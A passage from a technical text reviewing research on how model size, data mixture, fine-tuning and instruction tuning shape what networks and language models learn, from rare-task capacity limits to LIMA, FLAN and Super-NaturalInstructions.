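| 6 | Common task, feature 5 | 0.95 × 1/25 | 0.038 |
| 7 | Rare task, feature 2 | 0.05 × 1/4 | 0.013 |

A network of width four keeps only common-task features and learns nothing about the rare task. At width five, the fifth unit is used for the rare task, because 0.050 is more than 0.038. It removes 68 percent of the error on that task.

The narrower network could represent most of the rare task, since its four units would remove 97 percent of the error if it trained on that task alone. It fails on the mixture because improving further on the common task reduces the overall error more. Changing the mixture can therefore help as much as adding a unit. If the rare task made up 6 percent of the data, its main feature would have a utility of 0.060, compared with 0.059 for the common task's fourth feature, and the network would use one of its four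 units for the rare task.

A fairly common task can also be at a disadvantage if its error depends on many weak features, because most of those features have low utility. Frequency alone therefore doesn't determine the order of learning. In one experiment in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, the rarest task was also the most complex, and its features' strength fell more slowly from one feature to the next than in the other tasks. Networks learned its third feature before some of the weaker features of more frequent tasks.

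When Huang and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of 32 tasks, the errors closely matched the predictions. They also trained networks of six widths for a million steps instead of the usual 100,000. Tasks that a network had not learned by step 100,000 were still unlearned at the end.

### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

Utility predicts what the best network of a given size contains, but it doesn't explain how training produces that network or why a small network retains so little from examples of a rare task.

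A network with a single unit shows the mechanism. Suppose the unit mostly represents the common task, and a small angle θ measures how far it has turned towards the rare one. A training step of size η on the rare task multiplies θ by about 1 + 2η, and a step on the common task multiplies it by about 1 − 2η. After G common steps in a row, about e^(−2ηG) of the angle remains. At the frequencies in the table, an average of 19 common steps follow each rare one. If η is 0.01, the rare step increases θ by 2 percent, and the 19 common steps then reduce it by about 32 percent.

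Once a wider network has learned the common tasks, they stop erasing what it learns from rare examples. Huang and colleagues prove that the common tasks' pull on the shared layer is at most 2√(λ₁δ), where λ₁ is the highest utility among the common features and δ is the total utility of the common features that the layer doesn't yet represent. As δ approaches zero, the common tasks hardly change the layer, so the network keeps what it learned from a rare example until the next one arrives.

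The researchers tested this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presenting all the missed examples in one batch, so that its overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but forgot it before the next, while wide networks retained part of what they had learned and added to it with later batches. Storing something about particular examples was thus a step towards learning the pattern they shared.

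### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with language models of the OLMo design, in five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They pretrained the models on up to 210 billion tokens of general text, into which they inserted small invented tasks that normal text would not contain.

In one task, each of 100 random words had a hidden value from 0 to 99. A training item consisted of two of these words and a label word showing whether the first had the lower value. In "address analyze pony", "pony" meant that "address" had the lower value. In the other task, the third word was the one whose value equalled the sum of the first two words' values, wrapping round at 100. The models trained on half of each task's 10,000 possible items, and the other half tested whether the models had learned the hidden values.

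Item frequency ranged from about 1,000 per training batch to one in every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones and also got the held-out items right. In the addition task, only larger models at the higher frequencies made the delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing.

When the comparison task appeared 10 to 100 times per batch, models with the same loss on ordinary text had about the same loss on the task, whatever their size, so the larger ones only learned faster. When it appeared only once per batch, or roughly once every four million tokens, the smaller models stopped improving at the task one after another, while the larger ones continued to improve. Each training item would have appeared only about ten times during the run.

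The models also did worse when the researchers inserted 100 items every 100 batches than when they inserted one in every batch, although the total was the same. The researchers then measured how much the updates from ordinary text overlapped with the direction that mattered for the task. The overlap averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model and varied widely from batch to batch, but it was almost exactly zero in the 1-billion-parameter model.

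This is good evidence that the mechanism operates in real language models as well as the simplified network. But the evidence comes from two artificial tasks and from models that are small by current standards. The researchers did not test models trained on far more data relative to their size, as many current models are. They also regard their explanation as one of several, since larger models can also represent more and learn more from each example.

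In independent experiments, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a sharper version of the same pattern. For *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, they mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into general web text. As they increased the model's size, the share of facts it recalled stayed near zero up to a threshold, then rose quickly to more than 60 percent. The share of biographies in the data also had a threshold. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing when biographies made up 25 percent of the text or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30 percent.

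More training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20 percent of the training data, the 70-million-parameter model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and could still reproduce almost none. It had enough capacity to store them all. At 47 bits per person, the figure for similar biographies in the previous section, the whole set comes to 15 million bits, about a ninth of what the model could store at 2 bits per parameter. Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack. A model of limited size gains more by using its capacity on web text until the biographies appear often enough to be worth storing, which is essentially the utility rule. Consistent with this, the models memorized more people when the researchers removed some of the biographies at random, so that each remaining one appeared more often.

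Similar thresholds appeared when models had to learn a method. Gu and colleagues replaced web pages that mentioned the word "slope" with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points. There were about 99 million possible questions, so a model could hardly succeed by memorizing answers. Performance again jumped at a certain model size, and when the examples made up a certain share of the training data.

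### What changes in fine-tuning

All these models learned common and rare tasks together, either from scratch or during pretraining. In fine-tuning, the developer chooses the data, so a task that made up a millionth of the pretraining text can make up all of the fine-tuning data, with no ordinary text to overwrite what the model learns. A small model that failed to learn a task from the mixture may therefore still learn it from a few thousand chosen examples. Huang and colleagues make the same point, and their experiments with simplified networks used only tasks that each network could have learned.

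Fine-tuning a model on a new task without the old data can overwrite what it learned before. Marek and colleagues found that, if the model still has free capacity, a developer can almost entirely prevent this without access to the original pretraining data. Before fine-tuning, the developer has the model write samples of text, then includes those samples in the training.

Earlier training may also make a small model worse at learning something new. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained image networks on randomly labelled pictures and then on a normal task. Small networks ended up scoring lower on the normal task than identical networks that had started with it, even though they had enough capacity to learn it. In wide networks, the order made almost no difference. Small networks also reused more of the units that had been most active on the random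 labels.

Harwani and Zheng's results for language models are harder to interpret. Models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters spent the first half of pretraining on code, mathematics, German or Finnish and the second half mostly on English. They finished with a higher loss on English than models that had started with English, but the models that started with English had seen about twice as much of it. Harwani and Zheng argue that half the training was enough for the models to largely stop improving, which would make the extra English a minor factor. They narrowed the gap by replacing 30 percent of the training updates with English text from the start, but this also increased the total amount of English, so it doesn't separate the effect of order from that of quantity.

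These experiments don't test whether a larger model extends a fine-tuned pattern to more unseen cases, but they suggest where any advantage might come from. Letters about the accounts of dead relatives make up a tiny share of general text, and a larger model is more likely to have learned how people answer them. If so, the bank's 4,000 examples would only have to preserve the model's knowledge that estates work differently and get the model to use it when the daughter writes.

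## What fine-tuning takes from pretraining

Fine-tuning can adapt a model with billions of parameters using only a few thousand examples because the model can already read and write, and often needs only a small change. Researchers have measured how small by restricting what fine-tuning can alter and checking whether it still works.

### Intrinsic dimension

Ordinary fine-tuning can move each of a model's D parameters separately. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained only d numbers and spread their effect over the whole model:

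θ = θ₀ + P · v

Here θ₀ is the list of pretrained parameters, v is a list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix that converts v into a change to all D parameters. Since v starts at zero, training begins at the pretrained model. It can then move the parameters only along d randomly chosen directions.

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that gives a good enough model. Aghajanyan and colleagues count a model as good enough if it reaches 90 percent of the score from full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gets 85 percent right, the model needs 76.5 percent. This standard is fairly lenient, because on a yes-or-no task, where guessing gets 50 percent, a model that scores 76.5 percent has made only about three quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing.

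RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model with about 355 million parameters, needed only 207 trainable numbers to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 to judge whether two questions do. The older, smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030, respectively. The true minimums are probably lower, because random directions are a crude way to search.

A low intrinsic dimension suggests that the good settings near the pretrained model are more like a wall of a room than a point in it. A random line through the room will almost certainly miss any given point, but it will hit a wall. This would explain why random directions lead to useful settings.

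Pretraining seems to reduce the number of free parameters needed to fine-tune a model for a new task. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured this number, called the intrinsic dimension, for six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell throughout, although the model never saw those tasks in pretraining. Larger existing models also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions, though they differed in pretraining method as well as size.

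*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used even fewer trainable numbers, in a variant of LoRA that shares them across many layers. Reinforcement learning on 13 numbers raised a Qwen2.5 model with about 7 billion parameters from 76 to 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 120 numbers, it reached 95 percent. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached only 83 percent with 13 numbers and 84 percent with 120. The researchers suggest that SFT needs more trainable numbers because it trains the model to reproduce every detail of an answer, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

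Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, which cannot hold a method for solving word problems, so the model must already have had one. The researchers theorize that training changed only its style, perhaps by making it write longer solutions. Part of the gain may be even more superficial, since in another set-up in the paper, the same model scored 88 percent without any training. In that set-up, training 13 numbers raised its average over six mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, and full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2.

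This is a favourable case because the model had already been through instruction training, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters to reach the same performance. The experiments cover only mathematics.

### A bound that ignores the parameter count

Intrinsic dimension also gives a reason why a huge model can generalize from a small fine-tuning set. Suppose each of the d numbers can take r different values. Fine-tuning can then produce at most rᵈ different models. Take any one of them and test it on m random examples. The chance that its error rate on new cases is higher than on those examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). The chance that this happens for at least one of the rᵈ models is at most rᵈ times as large. To keep that chance small, ε has to be about √(d · ln r / 2m). Aghajanyan and colleagues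 state the result without the constants:

error on new cases ≤ error on training examples + O(√(d/m))

The full parameter count D does not appear because only v depends on the fine-tuning examples. The pretrained parameters and the random matrix are fixed before fine-tuning, so they do not add to the set of models it can produce.

With 16-bit numbers, r is 65,536. For the question task, with about 363,000 training examples and d at 774, the formula allows a gap of about 11 percentage points between training and new cases. For the sentence task, with about 3,700 examples and d at 207, it allows a gap of about 56 points, so it can't guarantee better than chance on a yes-or-no task. If d were the full 355 million parameters, the bound would be useless for both tasks.

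The bound applies only to models trained in this restricted way, and nobody had shown that ordinary fine-tuning stays within so few dimensions. Like the classical guarantees, the bound doesn't cover cases from a different source, such as the bank's first customer whose father has died.

### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a much-cited paper, generalized the idea that fine-tuning adds little into the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns nearly everything it knows and can do in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it what form its answers to users should take. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to fine-tune it.

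"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, 750 from online forums and how-to guides and 250 written by hand. People compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, and they tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. The researchers also checked 20 prompts that resembled nothing in the training set and found nine excellent answers, seven acceptable ones and four failures. The result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

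Preference ratings can favor a model that gets more answers wrong. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent of GSM8K problems, and the mathematics copy solved 46.5 percent. Yet GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84 percent of the time and the mathematics copy's less than 1 percent of the time.

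Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted errors by type in models trained on increasing amounts of data. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. This is good evidence against the claim that a few examples are enough for every task. It doesn't show that the models learned new abilities from the later examples, because they might have become better at using abilities they already had.

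*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines the superficial part as whatever a model can gain by changing only its final output layer. Such changes were enough to make answers safe and non-toxic, but left a gap on mathematics and on questions that test truthfulness. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that an ability can be present in a model without being readable at its last layer. They propose measuring how much information someone has to add to the model:

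C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on T, given θ, is at least δ }

The information that task T requires beyond the pretrained model θ can be measured as the length of the shortest program P that reaches score δ on T when P can use θ. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or an adapter. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so many programs were built and the shortest one for each score was recorded.

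Before adaptation, the three base models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2 percent. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 percent, and larger programs hardly helped. The first few hundred bytes therefore give most of the improvement, and later gains take far more bytes. This fits both LIMA's claims and those of its critics.

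The researchers also compared stages of training. The best GSM8K score they could reach with a 7-billion-parameter model was 1.1 percent from random parameters and 67.6 percent after pretraining. Pretrained models sometimes needed a long program to reach their top score, up to 6.2 gigabytes for a model with 3 billion parameters. Once the developers had fine-tuned these models for general use, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. In this account, pretraining makes a good score possible, and later training makes it reachable with a short program. However, the developers had included GSM8K training problems in that later training, which probably explains part of the drop in program length.

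The amount of information a model needs from fine-tuning depends on the model as well as the task. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, compressed trained LoRA adapters until they kept 90 percent of the improvement from fine-tuning. For the same mathematics data, the adapters needed 0.41 bits per value on one Qwen model and 1.03 on a closely related model specialized in mathematics. Tagging financial reports needed fewer bits than mathematics on six of seven models, but more on the seventh. A developer therefore can't tell from the examples alone how much a model will have to learn.

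### A removable layer over old abilities

If fine-tuning changes so little, the original abilities should still be present in the model. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2024), Jain, Kirk and colleagues looked for them in small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly. In the main experiment, a model learned in pretraining to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a. Fine-tuning then taught it to count b. In some runs, the researchers added a shortcut to the fine-tuning data by giving every string exactly one more b than a.

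Models that had rarely counted b in pretraining took the shortcut. They did well on new strings with one more b than a and badly on the rest, which is what one would expect if they were still counting a and adding one. The researchers checked this in three ways:

- **Pruning.** They removed the neurons that most interfered with counting a. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons brought back the old ability, and the model got worse at counting b.
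- **Probing.** They trained a simple linear classifier on the model's internal values. It could still read off the number of a's, although the model no longer gave that number as its answer.
- **Retraining.** They trained the model to count a again. Models that had often counted b in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had rarely done so took about 3,000, compared with 4,500 for a model that had first learned to count b and was now learning a.

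Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper. They found similar behaviour in language models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned a model to stop writing plot twists, until only 12 percent of its stories had one. After 30 steps of training it to write twists again, 56 percent did. A model pretrained on stories without twists also started at 12 percent, but reached only 31 percent after the same 30 steps.

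With a higher learning rate and no shortcut in the data, fine-tuning changed the old ability itself, and the model attended to different letters. The wrapper is therefore typical of fine-tuning with a low learning rate on a task for which the model already has a usable ability, even if that ability is wrong for the new task. When the data contains the shortcut, counting the letter "a" and adding one gives the right answer for every training example.

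David and colleagues found something similar in models with billions of parameters. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on mathematics problems with correct final answers but explanations taken from other problems, and its GSM8K score fell from 77.6 to 23.7 percent. When they compressed the adapter so heavily that much of its detail was lost, the score rose to 82.9 percent. Most of this recovery came from shrinking the adapter's change to the model. The bad training had evidently not removed the model's ability to do mathematics.

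Fine-tuning on good data can make a model worse at related problems it could already solve. On harder mathematics problems, a model fine-tuned on the correct explanations kept only 44 percent of the base model's accuracy, while the model with the compressed, corrupted adapter kept 97 percent.

### When pretraining has dropped what a task needs

Fine-tuning can only bring out what pretraining has kept. An early sign that it doesn't keep everything came from image recognition. Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, collected more than 4,800 experiments with models of 10 million to 10 billion parameters. Each model had learned to label photographs from one of two very large collections. The researchers then compared its error on that pretraining task, e_pre, with its error on a new task, e_new, for which it got only a few examples per category:

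e_new = k · e_pre^α + e_IR

The constants k, α and e_IR are fitted for each new task. e_IR is the error that would remain if the model became perfect at its pretraining task, and for many tasks it was well above zero. It changed with the photograph collection used in pretraining, so it wasn't only due to ambiguous labels in the new task. For microscope images of bowel tissue, performance levelled off early, and features from the middle of the network worked better than those from its end. Abnar and colleagues conclude that in such cases the network lacks the detailed features the new task needs.

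*These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* (Yang, Zhang and Bottou, 2025) offers an explanation. A feature here is anything a network computes from its input and can use for its answer, such as whether a picture contains fur. Training keeps a feature if it reduces the error. Once the network has one feature, a second that gives the same information does not reduce the error further, so training tends to drop it, even though a later task may need it.

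The worked example has two features, φ₁ and φ₂, and four kinds of input. The right answer is "yes" for the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and "no" for (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each of four tasks uses three of these points, and pretraining mixes all four tasks. No straight line separates the yes points from the no points, so the best linear classifier misclassifies the rarest point and gets the other three right.

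Suppose the rarest point is (−1, 0). The rule "yes if φ₁ is above 0.5" then classifies the other three correctly, so the network doesn't need φ₂ for them. Suppose it keeps only φ₁ and is then fine-tuned on the task made up of (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). The yes points have φ₁ values of 1 and −1, and the no point has a value of 0, so no single cut-off separates them, although φ₂ would have solved the task. Retraining the last layer can't help, even with unlimited examples, and even though this task was part of pretraining.

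The networks of Huang and colleagues, described in the previous section, left out rare features because they had no room for them. Here a network drops features because they are redundant, so a larger network might drop them too. Results that Yang and colleagues take from earlier work fit this. Increasing an image network from 23.5 to 93.9 million parameters raised its accuracy on ImageNet, its pretraining task, from 75.6 to 77.6 percent, but its accuracy on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, fell from 37.9 to 37.3 percent. Four of the smaller networks, trained separately from different random starting points and then joined, reached 46.6 percent on iNaturalist with the same total number of parameters as the large one, apparently because each had kept different features.

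The proposed remedy is to train several networks briefly instead of one for a long time, then join their features and train a new last layer on them. The table shows accuracy in percent from the researchers' own experiments. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

| Pretraining on ImageNet | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, 450,000 steps | 78.4 | 33.7 | 71.0 |
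| Two networks, 200,000 steps each | 78.5 | 40.4 | 74.2 |
| Four networks, 100,000 steps each | 78.3 | 42.9 | 76.8 |
| Five networks, 80,000 steps each | 77.8 | 46.2 | 77.1 |

The five networks did slightly worse on the pretraining task and much better on the new ones, with less training in total. But they have five times as many parameters as the single network and take more compute to run. Yang and colleagues call the remedy incomplete.

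These experiments retrain only the last layer. The researchers argue that full fine-tuning has the same limit, because it moves the parameters so little that it mostly recombines features the network can already compute. Their argument is reasonable for gentle fine-tuning, but the changes in attention that Jain and colleagues saw at a higher learning rate suggest that fine-tuning can sometimes do more than recombine existing features.

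It isn't clear how much of this applies to language models, which the researchers didn't test. Their other main example comes from genetics, where small networks trained directly on each task scored higher on average than pretrained models with up to 2.5 billion parameters, but that result could have other causes. Training to predict every next word in general text probably leads a network to keep far more features than training to label photographs does, so a language model is less likely to lack the features an ordinary task needs. The risk is greater for specialized tasks whose important details rarely help predict general text.

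## Following instructions for tasks never trained on

The bank's 4,000 examples all show one task, answering a customer. None of them shows the fine-tuned model how to summarize a week of complaints if a manager asks it to. It may still be able to, because it learned to summarize in pretraining and because most developers put their models through an earlier round of fine-tuning called instruction tuning. In this round, the model trains on many different tasks, each with a description in ordinary language, such as "Translate this sentence into French". If the model learns to follow descriptions in general, it can do a task from its description without having trained on examples of it.

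### Holding out whole kinds of task

Testing whether a model can follow instructions for a new type of task requires holding out every dataset of that type, not just a few examples, because a model trained on three collections of film reviews has already been trained on the task in a fourth. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) therefore sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and held out whole clusters. To test a model on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they trained it only on other clusters and also left out paraphrase detection because it is so similar. Each held-out cluster needed its own training run.

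Each dataset had ten instruction templates. Up to three of these reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging whether one was positive. The resulting model, FLAN, had 137 billion parameters. Without any worked examples in the prompt, it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Copies trained on bare inputs and outputs, or with only the dataset's name in place of an instruction, did much worse on held-out tasks. Instruction tuning helped little on tasks that only required finishing a sentence or paragraph, because pretraining already teaches this. FLAN beat its untuned version on only three of seven such tasks.

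Wei and colleagues then repeated the training on models of five sizes, using about 40 tasks. The two largest, with 68 and 137 billion parameters, got much better at held-out tasks, while those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters got worse. They suggested that learning the 40 tasks might have filled the small models' capacity, while the large models had enough left to learn how to follow instructions. Their explanation is an early version of the claim that a large enough model will extend its training to new cases. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Learning for Physicists*, still gives it as a possible explanation.

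### Were the small models full?

If capacity means storage, the capacity explanation doesn't fit the numbers well. Fine-tuning took 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens, which is 246 million bits at 1 bit per token. An 8-billion-parameter model can store about 16 billion bits at the lower of the two common estimates, so the 40 tasks would take up at most 1.5 percent of it. For the 422-million-parameter model, the share would be about 29 percent.

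Later experiments are evidence against the idea that pretraining had already filled the models' capacity, so that new tasks overwrote old abilities. If that were true, training on more tasks should do more damage, and small models should get worse regardless of the details of training. The experiments contradict both predictions.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), published a few weeks after FLAN, used almost the same method on smaller models. Its main model, T0, had 11 billion parameters and trained on 39 datasets. Both T0 and a version with 3 billion parameters improved on all four held-out types of task. The researchers offered two explanations for the conflict with FLAN's 8-billion-parameter result. Their models had a different design and had learned in pretraining to fill in missing words, whereas FLAN's had learned to predict the next word.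 Their instructions were also more varied. One asks the model to imagine that it runs a question-and-answer website and must decide whether to merge two posts.

*What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) tested the first explanation. The study trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, with the same basic design and pretraining as FLAN's, on T0's tasks. The model's score on held-out tasks rose from 42.4 to 51.4 percent. Guessing would score 41.7 percent, so the score had little room to fall. But the model also improved from 44.2 to 50.4 percent on a wider set of about 30 tasks, where it started well above chance. (Three of those tasks were in its training data.) A model with a design closer to T0's and more than twice as many parameters reached 60.6 percent on the held-out tasks. The design therefore affects how much a model gains,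 but a model with FLAN's design doesn't necessarily get worse at 4.8 billion parameters. The gains also depended on dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorization.

The most direct test gave small models far more tasks. In 2022, Chung and colleagues at Google assembled a collection of 1,836 tasks and used it to train models with up to 540 billion parameters. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained five T5 models, with roughly 80 million to 11 billion parameters, on random subsets of 8 tasks, 25 tasks, and so on up to the whole collection. If 40 tasks can use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, these models should have reached their limits early. Only the smallest did better on held-out questions with fewer tasks than with all 1,836. The next smallest, with about 250 million parameters,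 was still improving at 1,836 tasks, even though it had fewer parameters than any of FLAN's small models and was trained on 46 times as many tasks.

Model size did matter for tasks the models had trained on. Scores on these peaked at around 200 training tasks and then fell, with larger drops in smaller models. This would be expected if tasks compete for a small network's capacity, as in the theory of Huang and colleagues described earlier. But performance on unfamiliar tasks kept rising.

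So FLAN's conjecture about why its small models got worse is probably wrong. The actual cause remains open, because nobody seems to have repeated the original experiment while changing one thing at a time. The training settings, too few tasks, and too little variety in the instructions are all more plausible causes than limited model capacity.

### How far 1,600 tasks get a model

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, measured how close a model comes on an unseen task to one trained on that task, which a gain over an untuned model doesn't show. With 88 contributors, they collected 1,616 tasks of 76 types. Each task came with a definition, 57 words long on average, and a few worked examples. They held out 12 of the types for testing, containing 119 tasks in English and 35 in other languages, and removed any training task that drew on the same source data as a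 test task. That left 757 tasks for training in English.

The scores below measure how much a model's answers on the English test tasks overlap in wording with the reference answers. A score of 100 means identical wording. All models read each task's definition and two worked examples.

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer of a worked example | – | 28.5 |
| T5, without instruction tuning | 11 billion | 30.2 |
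| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3, without instruction tuning | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct, trained on the 757 tasks | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5, trained on the test tasks themselves | 11 billion | 74.3 |

Instruction tuning closed about 72 percent of the gap between the 11-billion-parameter model's untuned score and the score of a model trained on 1,000 examples of each test task. In the other languages, the corresponding scores were 66.1 and 94.0. T0 had done well on its own held-out tasks but scored low here, where the instructions were much longer than those it was trained on and written in a different style.

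Closing the remaining gap seems to take little training data. *Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners* (2023) further trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Tk-Instruct on the 119 test tasks. With 6 percent of the available training data, this model matched a strong model trained on all of it.

Wang and colleagues also found that each doubling of the number of tasks added about the same number of points, as did each doubling of the model's size. Using more than 64 examples of each task didn't help. A model with 770 million parameters trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, while one with 3 billion parameters trained on 128 tasks scored 48.4, so in this range, training on about six times as many tasks made up for using a model a quarter of the size.

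### Different instructions, not more examples

Real tasks differ in difficulty, length and subject, so it is hard to tell why training on a larger collection of them helps. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) removed these differences in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* by making every instruction a rule for replacing one string of letters with another. The model must apply the rule to the first match in a word, so "an → ip" turns "banana" into "bipana". They trained small transformers from scratch on a million examples each, varying only the number of different rules in those examples, and tested the models on unseen rules.

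Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even though they saw thousands of examples of each rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even when there were so many rules that each appeared only a handful of times. The change happened abruptly at around 400 rules.

All these networks were the same size, about 5 million parameters, but those trained on more instructions were better at following new ones. This contradicts FLAN's conjecture that learning more instructions leaves a network less room for new ones. A network can fit the data for 200 rules by learning each rule separately, but with 10,000 it does better to learn how to apply rules in general. The threshold of 400 is specific to this toy task and doesn't show how many real tasks a language model needs, but the result makes it more plausible that FLAN's small models had too few tasks rather than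 too many.

The kind of variety in the training rules matters as well as the amount. Zhang and colleagues trained some models only on rules about strings with a special structure, such as repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated patterns (abcabc) or mirrored patterns. Models trained on one kind could apply new rules of that kind, but they scored zero on rules about less restricted strings. Adding repeated patterns to repeated letters didn't help, but training on all three kinds did if there were enough rules.

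The results broadly carried over to pretrained models. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters had to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the replacement by shifting its letters through the alphabet. It too needed many different instructions, and with few it handled only the cases in which there was nothing to replace. In a follow-up, *Only-IF* (2024), the same researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B to apply algebraic identities such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) to long expressions. With the number of examples fixed at 50,000, training on a greater variety of identities gave better results on new ones. They also trained a specialist model to apply a fixed set of identities and tested it on more deeply nested expressions than it had trained on. It did best when some of its training data came from outside its specialty.

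The bank has 4,000 examples of a single instruction. The model can learn a great deal from them about answering customers, but it gets no practice in telling one instruction from another. Its ability to summarize complaints for a manager has to come from earlier training.

### Gains without the meaning of the instruction

A model can also improve on an unseen task without understanding its description. Many of the tests are multiple-choice, and an untuned model often loses marks by rambling instead of choosing. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, investigated how much of the gain came from this. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks in altered forms:

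- **Stripped definitions.** For classification tasks, they cut the definition down to a list of the permitted answers. For most other tasks, they deleted it.
- **Misleading examples.** They replaced the worked example in the prompt with one that had the right format and a wrong answer.

Models trained and tested with stripped definitions did almost as well as models with full ones. Models trained with misleading examples did about as well as normally trained models with up to 50 training examples per task, but slightly worse with 200.

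Kung and Peng then compared the normal model with random guessing. After training on one example per task, the model gave a permitted answer to 97 percent of classification questions, up from 27 percent, and its accuracy rose from 12.8 to 43 percent. Choosing a permitted answer at random gives 42.6 percent accuracy, so almost all of the improvement could come from learning to answer in the right form.

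This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a higher score on held-out tasks as proof that a model follows instructions, but it is weaker evidence that models ignore instructions. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52 percent, well above guessing. When the researchers forced T0 to choose among the permitted answers, it scored 51 percent. Each alteration also left the model another way to work out the task. A model with a stripped definition still had two worked examples, and a model with a misleading example still had the definition. However, Kung and Peng report a similar result for T0's data, where the prompts contain no worked examples. FLAN's much larger model did need its instructions, although the copies trained without them were also tested on a format they had not seen in training.

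A later check by Kung and Peng is consistent with this. They tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 varied instructions instead of this collection. Removing the definitions at test time lowered its score by 3.4 points on classification and 9.6 points on tasks where it had to write an answer. So a model trained on more varied instructions does seem to use them. Kung and Peng tested no models larger than 7 billion parameters.

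### Current models and unfamiliar instructions

The results described so far come from 2021 to 2024 and from models that are weak by current standards. Today's models routinely carry out tasks their developers never listed, and few researchers still hold out clusters of standard tasks. Newer tests use instructions that a model can't satisfy by doing the usual thing in the usual format.

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) told Qwen3.5 models to choose a wrong option in a reading test, report the opposite of a film review's sentiment, or give double the answer to an arithmetic problem. The table shows how often a model gave the normal answer anyway, as a percentage of the questions it got right under normal instructions.

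| Parameters | Choose a wrong option | Report the opposite sentiment | Double the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 98.0 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 80.7 | 36.8 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 25.1 | 49.9 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 4.2 | 8.6 | 17.7 |

The small models mostly kept to their usual behavior, while the largest mostly followed the instruction. Between 4 and 9 billion parameters, whether models complied depended a lot on how the instruction was worded. The first two figures for arithmetic rest on very few questions, because those models could solve fewer than one in ten of the problems.

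This is the best recent evidence that size helps a model follow an instruction that conflicts with its training, but it doesn't show that small models fail to understand the instruction. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so they had to find the right answer and change it in one go. A small model might understand both steps but be unable to do them together.

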